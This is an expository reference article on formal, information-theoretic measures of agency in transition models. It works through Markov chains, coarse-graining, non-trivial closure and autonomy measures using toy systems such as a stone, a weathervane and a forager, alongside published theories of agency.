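# Formal measures of agency and the problem of finding agents in abstract models of a changing world

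## Transition models, abstractions and the problem of finding the agent

Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists use "agent" loosely to mean something that acts, perceives its surroundings and pursues goals. The term usually covers people, dogs and bacteria, but not stones or soap bubbles. A formal measure of agency takes a mathematical model of a world and one part of that world, and returns a number meant to express how much of an agent that part is. Work on such measures comes mostly from artificial life (the study of life-like processes in computers and other artificial media), information theory and statistical physics.

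A physical model specifies the states a world can be in and the rule by which one state follows another, but it doesn't specify which parts of the world are agents. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, supposes that the laws of physics determine everything that happens, either with certainty or with fixed probabilities, and that they are the same everywhere. The same laws therefore apply in a region of space with a person in it and in a region without one. Biehl notes that regions without agents are usually far less dangerous, so the difference between the regions must lie in something other than the laws.

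Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, point out that once the rule is given, no pattern inside the world can make anything happen beyond what the rule brings about, which seems to leave no room for action. They therefore define action by comparing possible histories. An entity acts at some moment if, in another possible history, some entity occupies the same variables in exactly the same surroundings but continues differently at the next step. The surroundings are therefore not enough to predict which continuation will occur. Purely random events can satisfy this definition, and Biehl and Polani leave it to a separate account of entities or of goals to exclude them.

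A thought experiment in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation* (Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, 2016) shows how demanding the task is. In it, a model of the whole biosphere is exact enough that things corresponding to living organisms appear when it runs. The task is to identify them using only the model's intrinsic properties. Words like "perception" and "goal" cannot be used unless they are first defined in terms of the model's dynamics. Biehl and colleagues propose first finding everything that persists, including rocks and crystals, and then separating the agents from the rest.

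### Transition models and trajectories

A transition model is a set of possible states plus a rule giving, for each state, the probability of every next state. If those probabilities depend only on the present state, the model is a Markov chain. Biehl works with Markov chains because they include cellular automata. These are grids of cells that all update by the same rule, so they are small models of a universe with uniform laws.

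Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, writes the rule as a square table with one row for each present state and one column for each next state, so that every row adds up to 1. The table and a starting distribution together fix the odds of everything that follows. A small example, which Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, take from an older textbook, is the weather in the Land of Oz:

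| Today | Sun tomorrow | Rain tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rain | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A trajectory is a sequence of states that the model can produce. Starting from a sunny day, the trajectory sun, rain, rain, snow has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 1 in 16. No trajectory contains two sunny days in a row.

### Abstractions, and when they keep a rule of their own

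An abstraction, or coarse-graining, is a map that merges many detailed states into one coarser state. For example, calling a bird "alive" merges an enormous number of molecular arrangements. Any description of agents relies on this kind of merging. The coarser states may or may not follow a rule that can be stated without the detailed ones.

In the Oz weather example, rain and snow can be merged into a single state, "bad weather", because the chance of sun tomorrow is 1/4 from either. In the merged model, bad weather always follows sun, and sun follows bad weather one time in four. Chakraborty gives the general condition, which is a theorem of Kemeny and Snell. The merged process is a Markov chain for every starting distribution if and only if, for any two merged states A and B, the probability of moving from A to B is the same from every detailed state inside A. This is called strong lumpability.

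Merging sun and rain into "no snow" instead fails the condition, because the chance of snow tomorrow is 1/2 from sun but only 1/4 from rain. When the weather has been running for a long time and it is not snowing today, the table gives a 37.5% chance of snow tomorrow if it snowed yesterday and about 31% if it did not. The underlying weather stores nothing about yesterday, but yesterday's snow is a clue to whether today's "no snow" is sun or rain. This complicates any measure of agency that gives a system a higher score for carrying its past forward, since a badly chosen abstraction can make a system appear to have memory when it has none.

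An abstraction of a transition model usually does not follow its own rule. One exception is the Ehrenfest urn, in which labelled balls lie in two urns and each step moves one randomly chosen ball to the other urn. The number of balls in the left urn follows its own rule because the balls are interchangeable. Atay and colleagues show how easily such symmetry breaks. In their model of voters who copy or contradict one another, the total number of "yes" voters follows its own rule if everyone meets everyone equally often. If the voters are split into two communities with weak ties between them, the total no longer follows its own rule, but the pair of community totals still does.

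Even a well-behaved abstraction can hide structure in the original model. Chakraborty constructs a four-state chain with steady one-way flows among its states, then merges the states in pairs. The merged chain satisfies the condition exactly, but it behaves like a series of independent fair coin tosses and retains none of the directed structure.

### Information in bits

Most measures of agency are built from a few quantities from information theory. The formulas below follow Atay and colleagues, with base-2 logarithms, so the quantities are in bits.

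Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has none. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Between a tossed coin and an accurate photograph of it, the mutual information is 1 bit; between two separately tossed coins it is 0.

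Conditional mutual information is what Y adds about X for someone who already knows Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

If two fair coins are tossed independently and Z records whether they match, the mutual information between the coins is zero. Given Z, it is 1 bit, because each coin's result can then be worked out from the other's.

These quantities also measure how badly an abstraction fails. Let X be the detailed state today, M the merged state today and M′ the merged state tomorrow. Atay and colleagues call the merged level informationally closed when I(M′;X|M) = 0, meaning that X adds nothing to a forecast of M′ made from M. Over the long run in Oz, merging rain with snow gives exactly 0, and merging sun with rain gives about 0.026 bits. Informational closure guarantees that the merged process is a Markov chain, but the converse does not hold.

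An abstraction can discard nearly all the information in the full state and still keep what is needed to forecast its own future. In an Ehrenfest urn with 100 balls, the full state has an entropy of 100 bits in the long run, while the number of balls on the left has an entropy of about 4.4 bits by Chakraborty's formula. The current count is still all that anyone needs to forecast later counts.

### System and environment

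Before asking whether something is an agent, one has to specify what that thing is. This is usually done by dividing the model's variables into a system, S, and an environment, E, which is everything else. The internal state is the value of S at one moment, and S′ is its value at the next. This division makes it easy to define a minimal notion of perception. Biehl and Polani group all the environment states that have the same effect on the system's next state, and each group is one possible perception. A system that continues in the same way whatever the environment does perceives nothing in this sense.

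The modeller often decides where the boundary between agent and environment lies. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026), a study of when simulated agents survive, partitions the variables into agents and a shared environment at the outset. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats the boundary as part of the experimental specification, along with the scale of observation and the time horizon, and warns that calling one side an agent does not establish where the boundary lies. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) rejects the boundary between body and environment in favour of one between a coarse level of description inside the system and the finer level beneath it. A fixed set of variables is also poorly suited to describing organisms that move and replace their own matter.

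If the score depends on choices that an observer makes, agency may belong to the observer's perspective and not to the system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises this objection against observer-relative accounts. The objection is fair, but it does not rule out measuring agency this way. A score can depend on a choice of boundary and still be a fact about the system within that boundary, much as a city's population depends on where the city limits run. It would be a serious problem if nothing in the dynamics favoured one boundary over another.

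### Observing and intervening

Mutual information is symmetric, so a photograph of a coin carries exactly as much information about the coin as the coin does about the photograph. We therefore can't use it to tell which of the two depends on the other. To find out, we have to change one and see whether the other changes. If we turn the coin over and retake the photograph, the photograph changes, but the coin stays the same if we paint over the photograph.

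Observing means finding which variables are correlated in the trajectories that actually occur. Intervening means setting a variable and letting the rule run from there. The intervention that matters most for measures of agency is scrambling, which destroys the correlation between system and environment but leaves the distribution of each unchanged. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, illustrate it with rocks and birds. Swapping rocks at random among the fields where they lie hardly changes how many have crumbled after a year. Doing the same to birds that remember where they have hidden food causes more of them to die, because their memories no longer match the forest around them.

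If its states are complete, a transition model can be used to compute the effects of interventions without adding anything to it. The table has a row for every joint state of S and E, including combinations that never arise on their own, so one replaces the starting distribution and runs the same rule. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which studies when a coarse level of description is self-contained, cautions that states which merely predict well support claims about what would have happened only if the system is fully observed, or if interventions respect the same conditional probabilities. A bad abstraction also makes interventions ambiguous. The effect of setting the weather in Oz to "no snow" depends on whether the intervener produces sun or rain.

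### Six toy systems

The six systems below were devised for this reference and are small enough to work out by hand. None of them changes its environment. In the stone, the weathervane and the parity switch, a new fair coin toss sets E at each step, and a separate fair toss sets the starting value of S. In the imprint, the forager and the pebble, a single fair toss sets E permanently, and S starts equal to E.

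| System | What S records | What E records | Rule for S′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | which of two faces is up | passing weather | S′ = S |
| Weathervane | which way it points | wind direction | S′ = E |
| Parity switch | lamp on or off | whether something pulls the cord | S′ = S if E = 0; S flipped if E = 1 |
| Imprint | shape of a fossil footprint | which of two animals made it | S′ = S |
| Forager | remembered food site, or dead | which of two sites has food | S′ = S if S = E; otherwise dead, and dead for good |
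| Pebble in a hollow | which side of a stream bed it lies on, or gone | which side has the hollow | S′ = S if S = E; otherwise gone, and gone for good |

Most people would call the forager an agent and none of the others. The stone persists without doing anything. The weathervane responds to its surroundings, but they completely determine its state. The parity switch depends on both its own past and the outside world, but its survival doesn't depend on whether it is on or off. The imprint carries accurate information about an animal, but would last just as long if the information were wrong. The forager has information about where the food is, goes where that information points, and survives or dies as a result. The pebble also survives by being in the right place, but it did not move itself there, and it has no memory that could have sent it elsewhere.

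The measures are tested against that intuition. It can be wrong, partly because a name like "forager" brings to mind a whole animal, of which the model contains almost nothing, but there is no better standard available. If a measure were judged only by its own definition, it could never be wrong, and a high score for a stone would count as a discovery about stones. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, a 2026 paper on agents and agenthood, similarly includes deliberate null cases because many apparent signs of agency are artefacts of modelling, as when someone mistakes an externally imposed schedule for a choice.

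The pebble is the hardest of the null cases. It has the same transition rule and starting distribution as the forager, except that one state is labelled "gone" instead of "dead". The table leaves out the forager's walk to the food because the walk happens within a single step. Any measure that uses only the table must therefore give the two the same number, and counting the forager as an agent but not the pebble requires a more detailed model.

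## What a measure of agency should satisfy

The forager keeps its memory of the food site, so an obvious first measure of agency is the preservation score, the share of steps on which a system's internal state stays the same. Anyone who thinks of agents as active would prefer the change score, the share of steps on which the state changes, which equals 1 minus the preservation score.

| System | Preservation score | Change score |
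|---|---|---|
| Stone | 1 | 0 |
| Weathervane | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Parity switch | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Imprint | 1 | 0 |
| Forager | 1 | 0 |
| Pebble in a hollow | 1 | 0 |
| Forager with a hunger clock | 0 | 1 |

The stone and the imprint never change. The forager and the pebble don't change either, because they start in the right place. The weathervane changes direction half the time, and the parity switch flips just as often.

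The forager and the stone therefore tie for the highest preservation score. They also tie for the lowest change score, below the weathervane. Combining the two scores doesn't help, because any formula that uses only these shares gives the forager and the stone the same number. Multiplying the shares, for example, rewards a mixture of steadiness and change, so the weathervane gets 1/4 while the forager and the stone get 0.

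The last row describes the same forager in more detail. Its state now includes a hunger clock that advances one reading at every step, from fed to peckish, hungry and starving, and then returns to fed. The clock affects nothing else, so the forager remembers the same site, goes to it and survives exactly as before. But its full internal state now changes at every step, so its preservation score falls from 1 to 0.

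A coarser description instead raises the preservation score. If we merge all the weathervane's directions into "on the roof", its score rises to 1. The same bird is in a new state at every moment if we describe it molecule by molecule, but changes state only once if we describe it as alive or dead, so its score depends more on the description than on the bird.

The closest published idea uses predictability instead of preservation. *Hybrid Life* (2022), a review of work on artificial life, describes a proposal under which a system has more agency the better its present state predicts its next one. This works better for the hunger clock, whose next reading follows with certainty from the present one, but the stone's next state also follows with certainty.

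### Requirements and the failures behind them

A better measure should give inert systems such as stones a low score, but stones are not the only problem. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) point out in *A Matter of Time*, a proposal for a general theory of biological agency, that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurring behaviour. A measure based on persistence alone would count all four as agents.

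Systems merely driven by their surroundings should also score low, but the change score ranks the weathervane above the forager. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) similarly requires a measure of autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing produces itself, to be zero if the environment produces all of the system's information. The paper rejects mutual information for this purpose because mutual information does not separate cause from coincidence. Biehl discusses a related condition, non-heteronomy, which requires that the history of the environment not determine the agent.

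The parity switch shows why "merely driven" is hard to define exactly. If we know only whether the lamp is on, or only whether something pulls the cord, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off next. If we know both, we can predict its next state with certainty. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), by Krakauer and colleagues, calls such cases complementary. Any measure that divides the credit for the next state between system and environment needs a convention for these cases.

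Agency should also come in degrees. Suppose the forager starts with the right site in memory with probability q. The memory is perfect at q = 1 and useless at q = 1/2. A yes-or-no measure must either treat q = 0.51 the same as q = 1 or switch from no to yes at some value in between that nothing in the model singles out. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agency through causal models, rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat.

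A measure of agency should not change when the states are renamed. The preservation score meets this requirement, but an obvious refinement, which measures the average size of the change, does not. If the hunger clock's readings are numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 in the order they occur, the average change is 1.5. If the numbers of the middle two readings are swapped, it becomes 2. Entropy and mutual information avoid the problem because they depend only on the probabilities of states. The requirement covers only renaming the system's states among themselves and the environment's among themselves. Renaming joint states freely could mix S with E, leaving no definite system to score.

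Adding irrelevant detail to a description should not change the score. The hunger clock is an example, and strong lumpability can explain why. Merging the four clock readings recovers the original table, with the same probabilities from every starting state. A clock that affected the forager's chance of finding food would fail this test, and a different score might then be justified. But passing the test isn't enough to show that a detail is irrelevant. The outside of a sealed box may follow its own simple rule whether or not there is a live animal inside. Adding the animal to the description passes the test, but the score should rise.

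The measure should not depend on a goal, sensor or action that the modeller supplies by hand. If we give the stone the goal of staying where it is, it succeeds every time. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any judgement about agency depends on choices of this sort. They mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees and so appears to have that as its goal. Supplying the sensors and actions causes a similar problem. Russell and Norvig's AI textbook defines an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) object in *Defining Agency* that definitions like this rely on terms that also need defining. We can't use actions to find the agents if we must already know what an agent is to recognise an action.

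Finally, a measure should be practical to calculate. Biehl and colleagues tested their measure on a 4 by 4 grid in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell has two possible states. Even this grid has 65,536 states, so its full transition table has about 4.3 billion entries. A 5 by 5 grid has about 34 million states and a table with more than a quadrillion entries. Their measure also compares every way of splitting a pattern into parts. A pattern that covers the whole 4 by 4 grid for three steps contains 48 cell values, and there are more than 10⁴⁴ ways to divide them into groups. They instead calculated the result for a single division.

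### Individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity

These requirements constrain the number but don't specify what it should measure. Barandiaran and colleagues start from a description they expect to be uncontroversial: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They derive three conditions from it and hold that each is necessary and that together they are sufficient.

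Individuality means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. An observer can group a table, a pen, a lamp and a computer into a "workplace", but nothing in the office makes them a unit. If an agent always needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would be an agent too and would need another observer, and so on. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this regress by looking for a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the network. The chemical reactions that build and repair a cell form such a network.

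Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity and doesn't merely undergo it. One might test for this by asking whose energy pays for the movement, but a gliding bird steers while the wind does nearly all the work. Another test would look for statistical evidence that changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings. This has trouble with a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it. Except for a split second at the start, gravity and air resistance dominate both descents. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry as the ability to alter the terms of the interaction:

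dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

In the first two equations, the system and its environment affect each other under a set of conditions Q. In the third, the system changes some of those conditions, p, during an interval T. For example, the diver's muscles push the body off solid ground, so that it interacts with the air instead.

Normativity means that some outcomes count as failures for the system itself, by a norm that comes from the system rather than from an observer's preferences. A bacterium can fail to reach food, for example, whereas no motion of a planet under gravity counts as a failure. *Generative models of living development* adopts the same three conditions and similarly separates an organism's own standards from success at a task, which is defined by an instruction, a benchmark or a designer.

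Barandiaran and colleagues illustrate the conditions with five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | yes | no | yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes |

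Only the bacterium is an agent in the interaction described. The kitten is an agent at other times, but here its mother is the one acting. The toy forager's case seems much like the kitten's. Its survival supplies a norm, but its table, which leaves out the walk to the food, contains no moment at which the forager changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment.

Turning these conditions into a measure is not straightforward. Barandiaran and colleagues describe their account of asymmetry as incomplete and acknowledge a potential problem over what counts as changing a parameter. They also argue that one cannot always redescribe the constraints in p as ordinary variables, citing the diver's relation to the cliff edge. In a transition model with complete states, however, the state already includes the diver's position relative to the edge, so p has nothing left to represent and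 the third equation becomes part of the first two. Using the condition in such a model requires finding the asymmetry within the transition rule.

### Metabolism, motility and counterfactual variation

Individuality raises a further problem because organisms don't stay on the same variables. Biehl and colleagues use their imagined model of the biosphere to identify three phenomena that any representation of agents must allow for.

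Metabolism makes it difficult to pick out an agent in a model that lists the position and motion of every particle. A bacterium takes in new molecules and expels old ones, so if we follow the particles that make it up today, we will eventually be tracking particles scattered through its surroundings and missing the ones that now belong to it.

A model that lists the strength of physical fields at each point in space would avoid this difficulty but have trouble with things that move. Following the same variables in such a model means watching a fixed region, and the bacterium can swim out of it. The region's preservation score would then fall, even though the bacterium is still alive somewhere else.

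Counterfactual variation concerns different histories of the same model. If the continents had started in slightly different places, living things could still have existed, but the variables that make up a bacterium in our history might not have been part of any organism. Even a small difference, such as whether an animal walks left or right, changes which variables the animal occupies.

Biehl and colleagues credit *The Information Theory of Individuality* with solving the first two problems, since its method selects the agent's variables separately at each step. It does not solve the third, because the method relies on quantities such as mutual information, which average over all possible states. At a given step, it must therefore assign the same variables to the agent in every history.

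The six toy systems don't test any of this, because S is the same variable at every step and in every history. A measure that ranks all six correctly could still be useless for finding a bacterium.

### Requirements that pull against each other

A list of reasonable requirements can be too restrictive. For measures of optimisation, six natural-looking requirements provably rule out almost everything except the average value of the outcomes. There is no comparable proof for the requirements above, but several of them conflict in practice.

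*Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) attributes many of the difficulties in measuring autonomy to one such conflict: an autonomous system has to be a whole distinct from its environment and also keep interacting with it. A measure that penalises every outside influence will favour the stone, while one that rewards responsiveness will favour the weathervane. A real forager has to learn from its surroundings where the food is and retain that information when the surroundings no longer supply it.

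The ban on goals supplied by hand conflicts with normativity. Norms divide outcomes into successes and failures, but a transition table contains only probabilities. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that universal laws alone do not yield norms, and they derive norms from what a system needs to continue. To apply this to a table, we have to know which states count as the system's death. The forager never leaves the state "dead", but the stone never leaves its present state either, so permanence is not enough to identify death. In the toy systems, the modeller labels the state "dead" by hand.

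Degrees of agency are also hard to combine with stability under refinement. If the hunger clock is equally likely to start at any of its four readings, its present reading carries 2 bits of information about the next one. A measure that counts all such information would give the forager with the clock a higher score than the forager without it, although both find food equally well.

One could avoid this by looking only at behaviour. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, asks whether internal structure should matter to autonomy, and compares measures on simple artificial agents that evolved different internal wiring for the same navigation task. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* argues that structure does matter. If we infer agency only from behaviour, a good enough mimic is an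 agent by definition. Behaviour can also hide a capacity, as when the best poker player loses because of bad cards. I find the point about mimics only partly persuasive, because the hunger clock is internal structure too.

 A measure that looks inside a system needs some way to ignore details of that kind.

Allowing for metabolism, motility and counterfactual variation makes the calculation much larger. On a 4 by 4 grid, there are 65,536 ways to choose which cells belong to the agent at one moment, including choosing none. Over three successive moments of a single trajectory, there are about 280 trillion.

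### How theories from 2026 order the conditions

Degrees of agency need not lie on a single scale. MacDermott and colleagues list eight dimensions, including the range of options a system has, its influence, how quickly it adapts and how coherently it pursues a goal. They judge AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to be more coherent than a human but to have far fewer options. Combining these dimensions into a single number requires choosing how much weight to give each one.

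López-Díaz and Gershenson reject a single scale for biological agency. They distinguish four conditions and give each a characteristic way of failing:

| Condition | What it requires | What falls short of it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system regenerates the constraints that keep it going, while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings | Order that the system does not maintain itself, as in a flame |
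| Goal-directedness | Its organisation favours outcomes that keep it viable | A goal assigned from outside, or a simple drift to equilibrium |
| Agency | A structure that the system itself maintains adjusts its dealings with the environment in anticipation of possible futures | Fixed feedback on variables chosen from outside, as in a thermostat |
| Open-endedness | The system can remake the variables, norms and possibilities that matter to it | Adjusting parameters within a fixed set of possibilities |

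In their main biological case, each condition builds on the one above it, but they call the order partial, meaning that it ranks some pairs of systems and not others. A chemical system can have a kind of memory without autonomy, and a machine that doesn't maintain itself can pursue a goal its designer gave it. If they are right that some systems are not comparable, a single score will impose a ranking where none exists.

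López-Díaz and Gershenson cite Barandiaran and colleagues as an example of an approach that identifies agency with robust goal-directedness or self-stabilisation, and object that this is too permissive. The criticism seems too harsh, because Barandiaran and colleagues' *Defining Agency* also requires the system to generate its own norms. The larger difference between the two accounts is that López-Díaz and Gershenson add anticipation.

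López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose several provisional measures. One of them, the Semantic Closure Index, measures what share of the structures connecting a system's signals to their effects the system produces or maintains itself. Structures that matter more to the system's viability get more weight. A thermostat would score 0, because a factory made its sensor and switch. To use the index, researchers must first declare a boundary, a scale and the variables that represent viability. They then disturb the system, check whether it restores what they disrupted, and repeat the analysis with other boundaries and scales. The repetition shows how far the result depends on these choices, which researchers still make by hand. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe their conditions as conceptual so far and hold that no single measure is sufficient.

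Kypreos (2026), in *From Negentropy to Norms*, also starts with self-maintenance and builds through the evaluation of gains and losses to morality. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* instead orders systems by how they process information. Systems in its first class react without memory. Those in the second have memory but follow a fixed rule, and those in the third change their own rule as a result of their activity. Belonging to the third class is necessary but not sufficient for agency.

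The weathervane belongs in the first class and the parity switch in the second. Like the parity switch, the forager has a memory and a fixed rule, so this condition would exclude it. But the line between the second and third classes is hard to draw in a transition model, where the overall rule never changes. If an animal's experience rewires its brain, a complete model includes the wiring in the animal's state and has one fixed rule for how that state develops. The animal's class then depends on whether the modeller calls the wiring a parameter or part of the state. Even the thermostat is hard to place, because the paper puts on/off thermostats in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch between fully on and fully off, in the second.

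Open-endedness raises the same issue on a larger scale. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that models with a fixed set of states are useful only while the relevant variables, rules and boundaries stay fixed, and that living things change them. A sufficiently detailed model could avoid this objection, since a new sense organ is a new arrangement of particles whose possible positions the model already includes. But such a model has no variable for the sense organ, so a measure of agency must include a way to identify it from the particles.

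## Measures of how far a system determines its own next state

Barandiaran and colleagues start from the idea that an agent does something by itself. A modeller who has divided a world into a system S and an environment E can use information theory to quantify "by itself", comparing how much information the present system and the present environment each give about the system's next state, S′. Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and colleagues developed the basic measures in *Information and Closure in Systems Theory* (2006) and *Autonomy* (2008). *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2020) shares three authors with these papers and uses the same quantities to define an individual.

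### Two ways to split the same information

Someone who knows the present states of both S and E has I(S,E;S′) bits of information about the system's next state. To split this total, suppose we learn S before E. Our uncertainty about S′ falls from H(S′) to H(S′|S), and then to H(S′|S,E), so

I(S,E;S′) = [H(S′) − H(S′|S)] + [H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,E)] = I(S;S′) + I(E;S′|S)

If we learn E before S, the same reasoning gives

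I(S,E;S′) = I(E;S′) + I(S;S′|E)

The total is the same whether we learn S or E first, but the system's share of it may differ. Any information about S′ that S and E each provide on their own counts towards whichever we learn first. Any information that they provide only together counts towards whichever we learn last.

| Quantity | What it measures | What it is taken to mean |
|---|---|---|
| I(S;S′) | What S alone tells us about S′ | Self-prediction; Krakauer and colleagues' "organismal" individuality |
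| I(E;S′∣S) | What E adds once we know S | Information flowing in from the environment; "driven" individuality |
| I(E;S′) | What E alone tells us about S′ | Dependence on the environment, direct or indirect |
| I(S;S′∣E) | What S adds once we know E | Autonomy; "colonial" individuality |

Krakauer and colleagues regard an individual as whatever carries information from its past into its future. On this view, an individual doesn't need a skin or a cell wall, and individuality is a matter of degree. They name three kinds of individuality because a system can carry information forward in more than one way, and it can score high on one kind and zero on another.

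In all six toy systems, S and E together settle the next state, which is equally likely to be either of two values. The total is therefore 1 bit every time, and the systems differ only in how it splits:

| System | I(S;S′) | I(E;S′∣S) | I(E;S′) | I(S;S′∣E) | Non-trivial closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weathervane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity switch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
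| Imprint | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forager | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pebble in a hollow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Self-prediction gives the stone the same score as the forager. The autonomy measure does worse, since it gives the stone and the parity switch 1 bit each and the forager 0 bits. The forager scores 0 bits because it always starts at the site with the food, so the food's location is enough to predict where the forager will be, and the forager's memory adds no information.

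### Non-trivial closure

Bertschinger and colleagues call a system closed when I(E;S′|S) = 0, meaning that the environment adds nothing to a forecast made from the system's own state. The stone is closed, but only because it has nothing to do with the weather. To set such cases aside, Bertschinger and colleagues define non-trivial closure as

I(S′;E) − I(S′;E|S)

The score is high when the system's next state is correlated with the environment but can be predicted from the system alone. This requires the system to already contain the relevant information about its environment, which Bertschinger and colleagues interpret as the system having a model of its surroundings. Equating the two ways of splitting the total shows that the score is also I(S;S′) − I(S;S′|E), the self-prediction that disappears once we know the environment.

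This measure improves on self-prediction. The stone and the weathervane score 0, and the forager scores 1. The hunger clock no longer affects the score, because its 2 bits appear in both I(S;S′) and I(S;S′|E) and cancel in the subtraction.

But the fossil footprint also scores 1. It carries information about the animal that made it, and we can predict its next state from its present one. The measure counts this information whether or not the system uses it. The pebble also scores 1, because its table is the same as the forager's.

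The parity switch's score of −1 is harder to interpret. Krakauer and colleagues split the total into information that comes only from S, information that comes only from E, information available from either (shared information) and information available only from the two together (complementary information). In general this split needs an extra definition, because the ordinary information quantities don't determine the four amounts. The toy systems don't need one, because each has only one of the four kinds. The stone's bit comes only from S, the weathervane's only from E and the parity switch's only from the two together. For the other three systems, either S or E is enough.

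Non-trivial closure equals the shared information minus the complementary information, so the two can cancel out. For example, a machine made of an imprint and a parity switch side by side, each with its own environment variable, scores 1 − 1 = 0. This is the same score as the stone's, although the machine both records its surroundings and responds to them.

Imperfect memory causes another problem. Suppose the forager remembers the right site with probability q, and the footprint has the same probability of matching the animal that made it. On the first step, the footprint's non-trivial closure is 1 − h(q) and the forager's is q − h(q), where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. At q = 0.9 these are 0.53 and 0.43, so the footprint scores higher than the forager. A forager with the wrong memory dies, and we can't predict this from its memory alone, so the environment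 adds information about its next state. On the next step the mistaken foragers are already dead and the environment adds nothing more. The forager's score then jumps to 0.9, although no surviving forager has changed.

The autonomy measure behaves even more strangely here, because it increases as the forager loses track of its food. On the first step, the forager's I(S;S′|E) equals h(q), which rises from 0 for a perfect memory to 1 bit for a useless one.

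### Who gets the credit for a correlation

Bertschinger and colleagues present their autonomy measure as tentative. It conditions on the environment's history as well as its present state, though this makes no difference to the scores in the table. They say the measure works if the system can't influence its environment and the two don't act in a complementary way. If the system fully controls its environment, they recommend I(S;S′) without conditioning. Between these extremes, it is ambiguous whether the system or the environment caused the correlations an observer sees.

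For example, one jay buries an acorn and remembers where, while another watches a rival bury an acorn and remembers the spot. Both memories match the acorn's location perfectly, so the distribution over S, E and S′ can be the same for both birds. But the environment matches the first bird's memory because that bird put the acorn there, so it seems wrong to attribute the match to the environment, whereas the second bird's information came from outside.

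Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of the measure, which resolves this ambiguity if the modeller knows which variables act on which. The footprint's next state depends only on its current state (S′ = S), so a causal account can treat it much like the stone. The forager's next state depends on both its own state and the environment's. Scrambling, the intervention used to measure semantic information, relies on the same difference. Knowing the causes doesn't help with the parity switch, because neither the lamp nor the cord determines the outcome alone.

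### Self-determination in the Game of Life

In *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2024), Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands compare the influence of a system and its environment on the system's next state in the Game of Life. They deliberately leave out the system's effect on its surroundings. They argue that in a minimal system this effect is no different in principle from wind eroding a rock, and that steering the environment would take more advanced capacities. Barandiaran and colleagues, by contrast, require an agent to change the terms of its interaction with the world.

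The simplest case is a single cell with its eight neighbours. A live cell stays alive if two or three neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The neighbours can be arranged in 256 ways. In the 28 arrangements with exactly two live neighbours, the cell keeps its current state. In the other 228, the neighbours alone determine its next state. Knowing only that two neighbours are alive therefore leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the cell's next state. Knowing only the cell's current state leaves about 0.91 bits if it is alive and 0.76 if it is dead.

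The same counts give the quantities used for the toy systems. If all 512 combinations of cell and neighbours are equally likely, I(S;S′) is about 0.011 bits, I(S;S′|E) is about 0.109 and I(E;S′|S) is about 0.835. Non-trivial closure is about −0.1. A cell in the Game of Life keeps its current state in about a ninth of its possible surroundings, and its neighbours alone determine its next state in the rest.

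Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands then examined patterns of several cells, such as the glider, which moves diagonally across the grid. They ran each pattern in every possible arrangement of the surrounding cells, between about 1 million and 17 million of them, and counted the resulting patterns. From the counts they calculated how uncertain the next pattern is given the present one. To measure the environment's influence, they took the surroundings in which one pattern turns into another and checked whether a different starting pattern would have turned into the same thing there, which would mean that the surroundings had determined the result.

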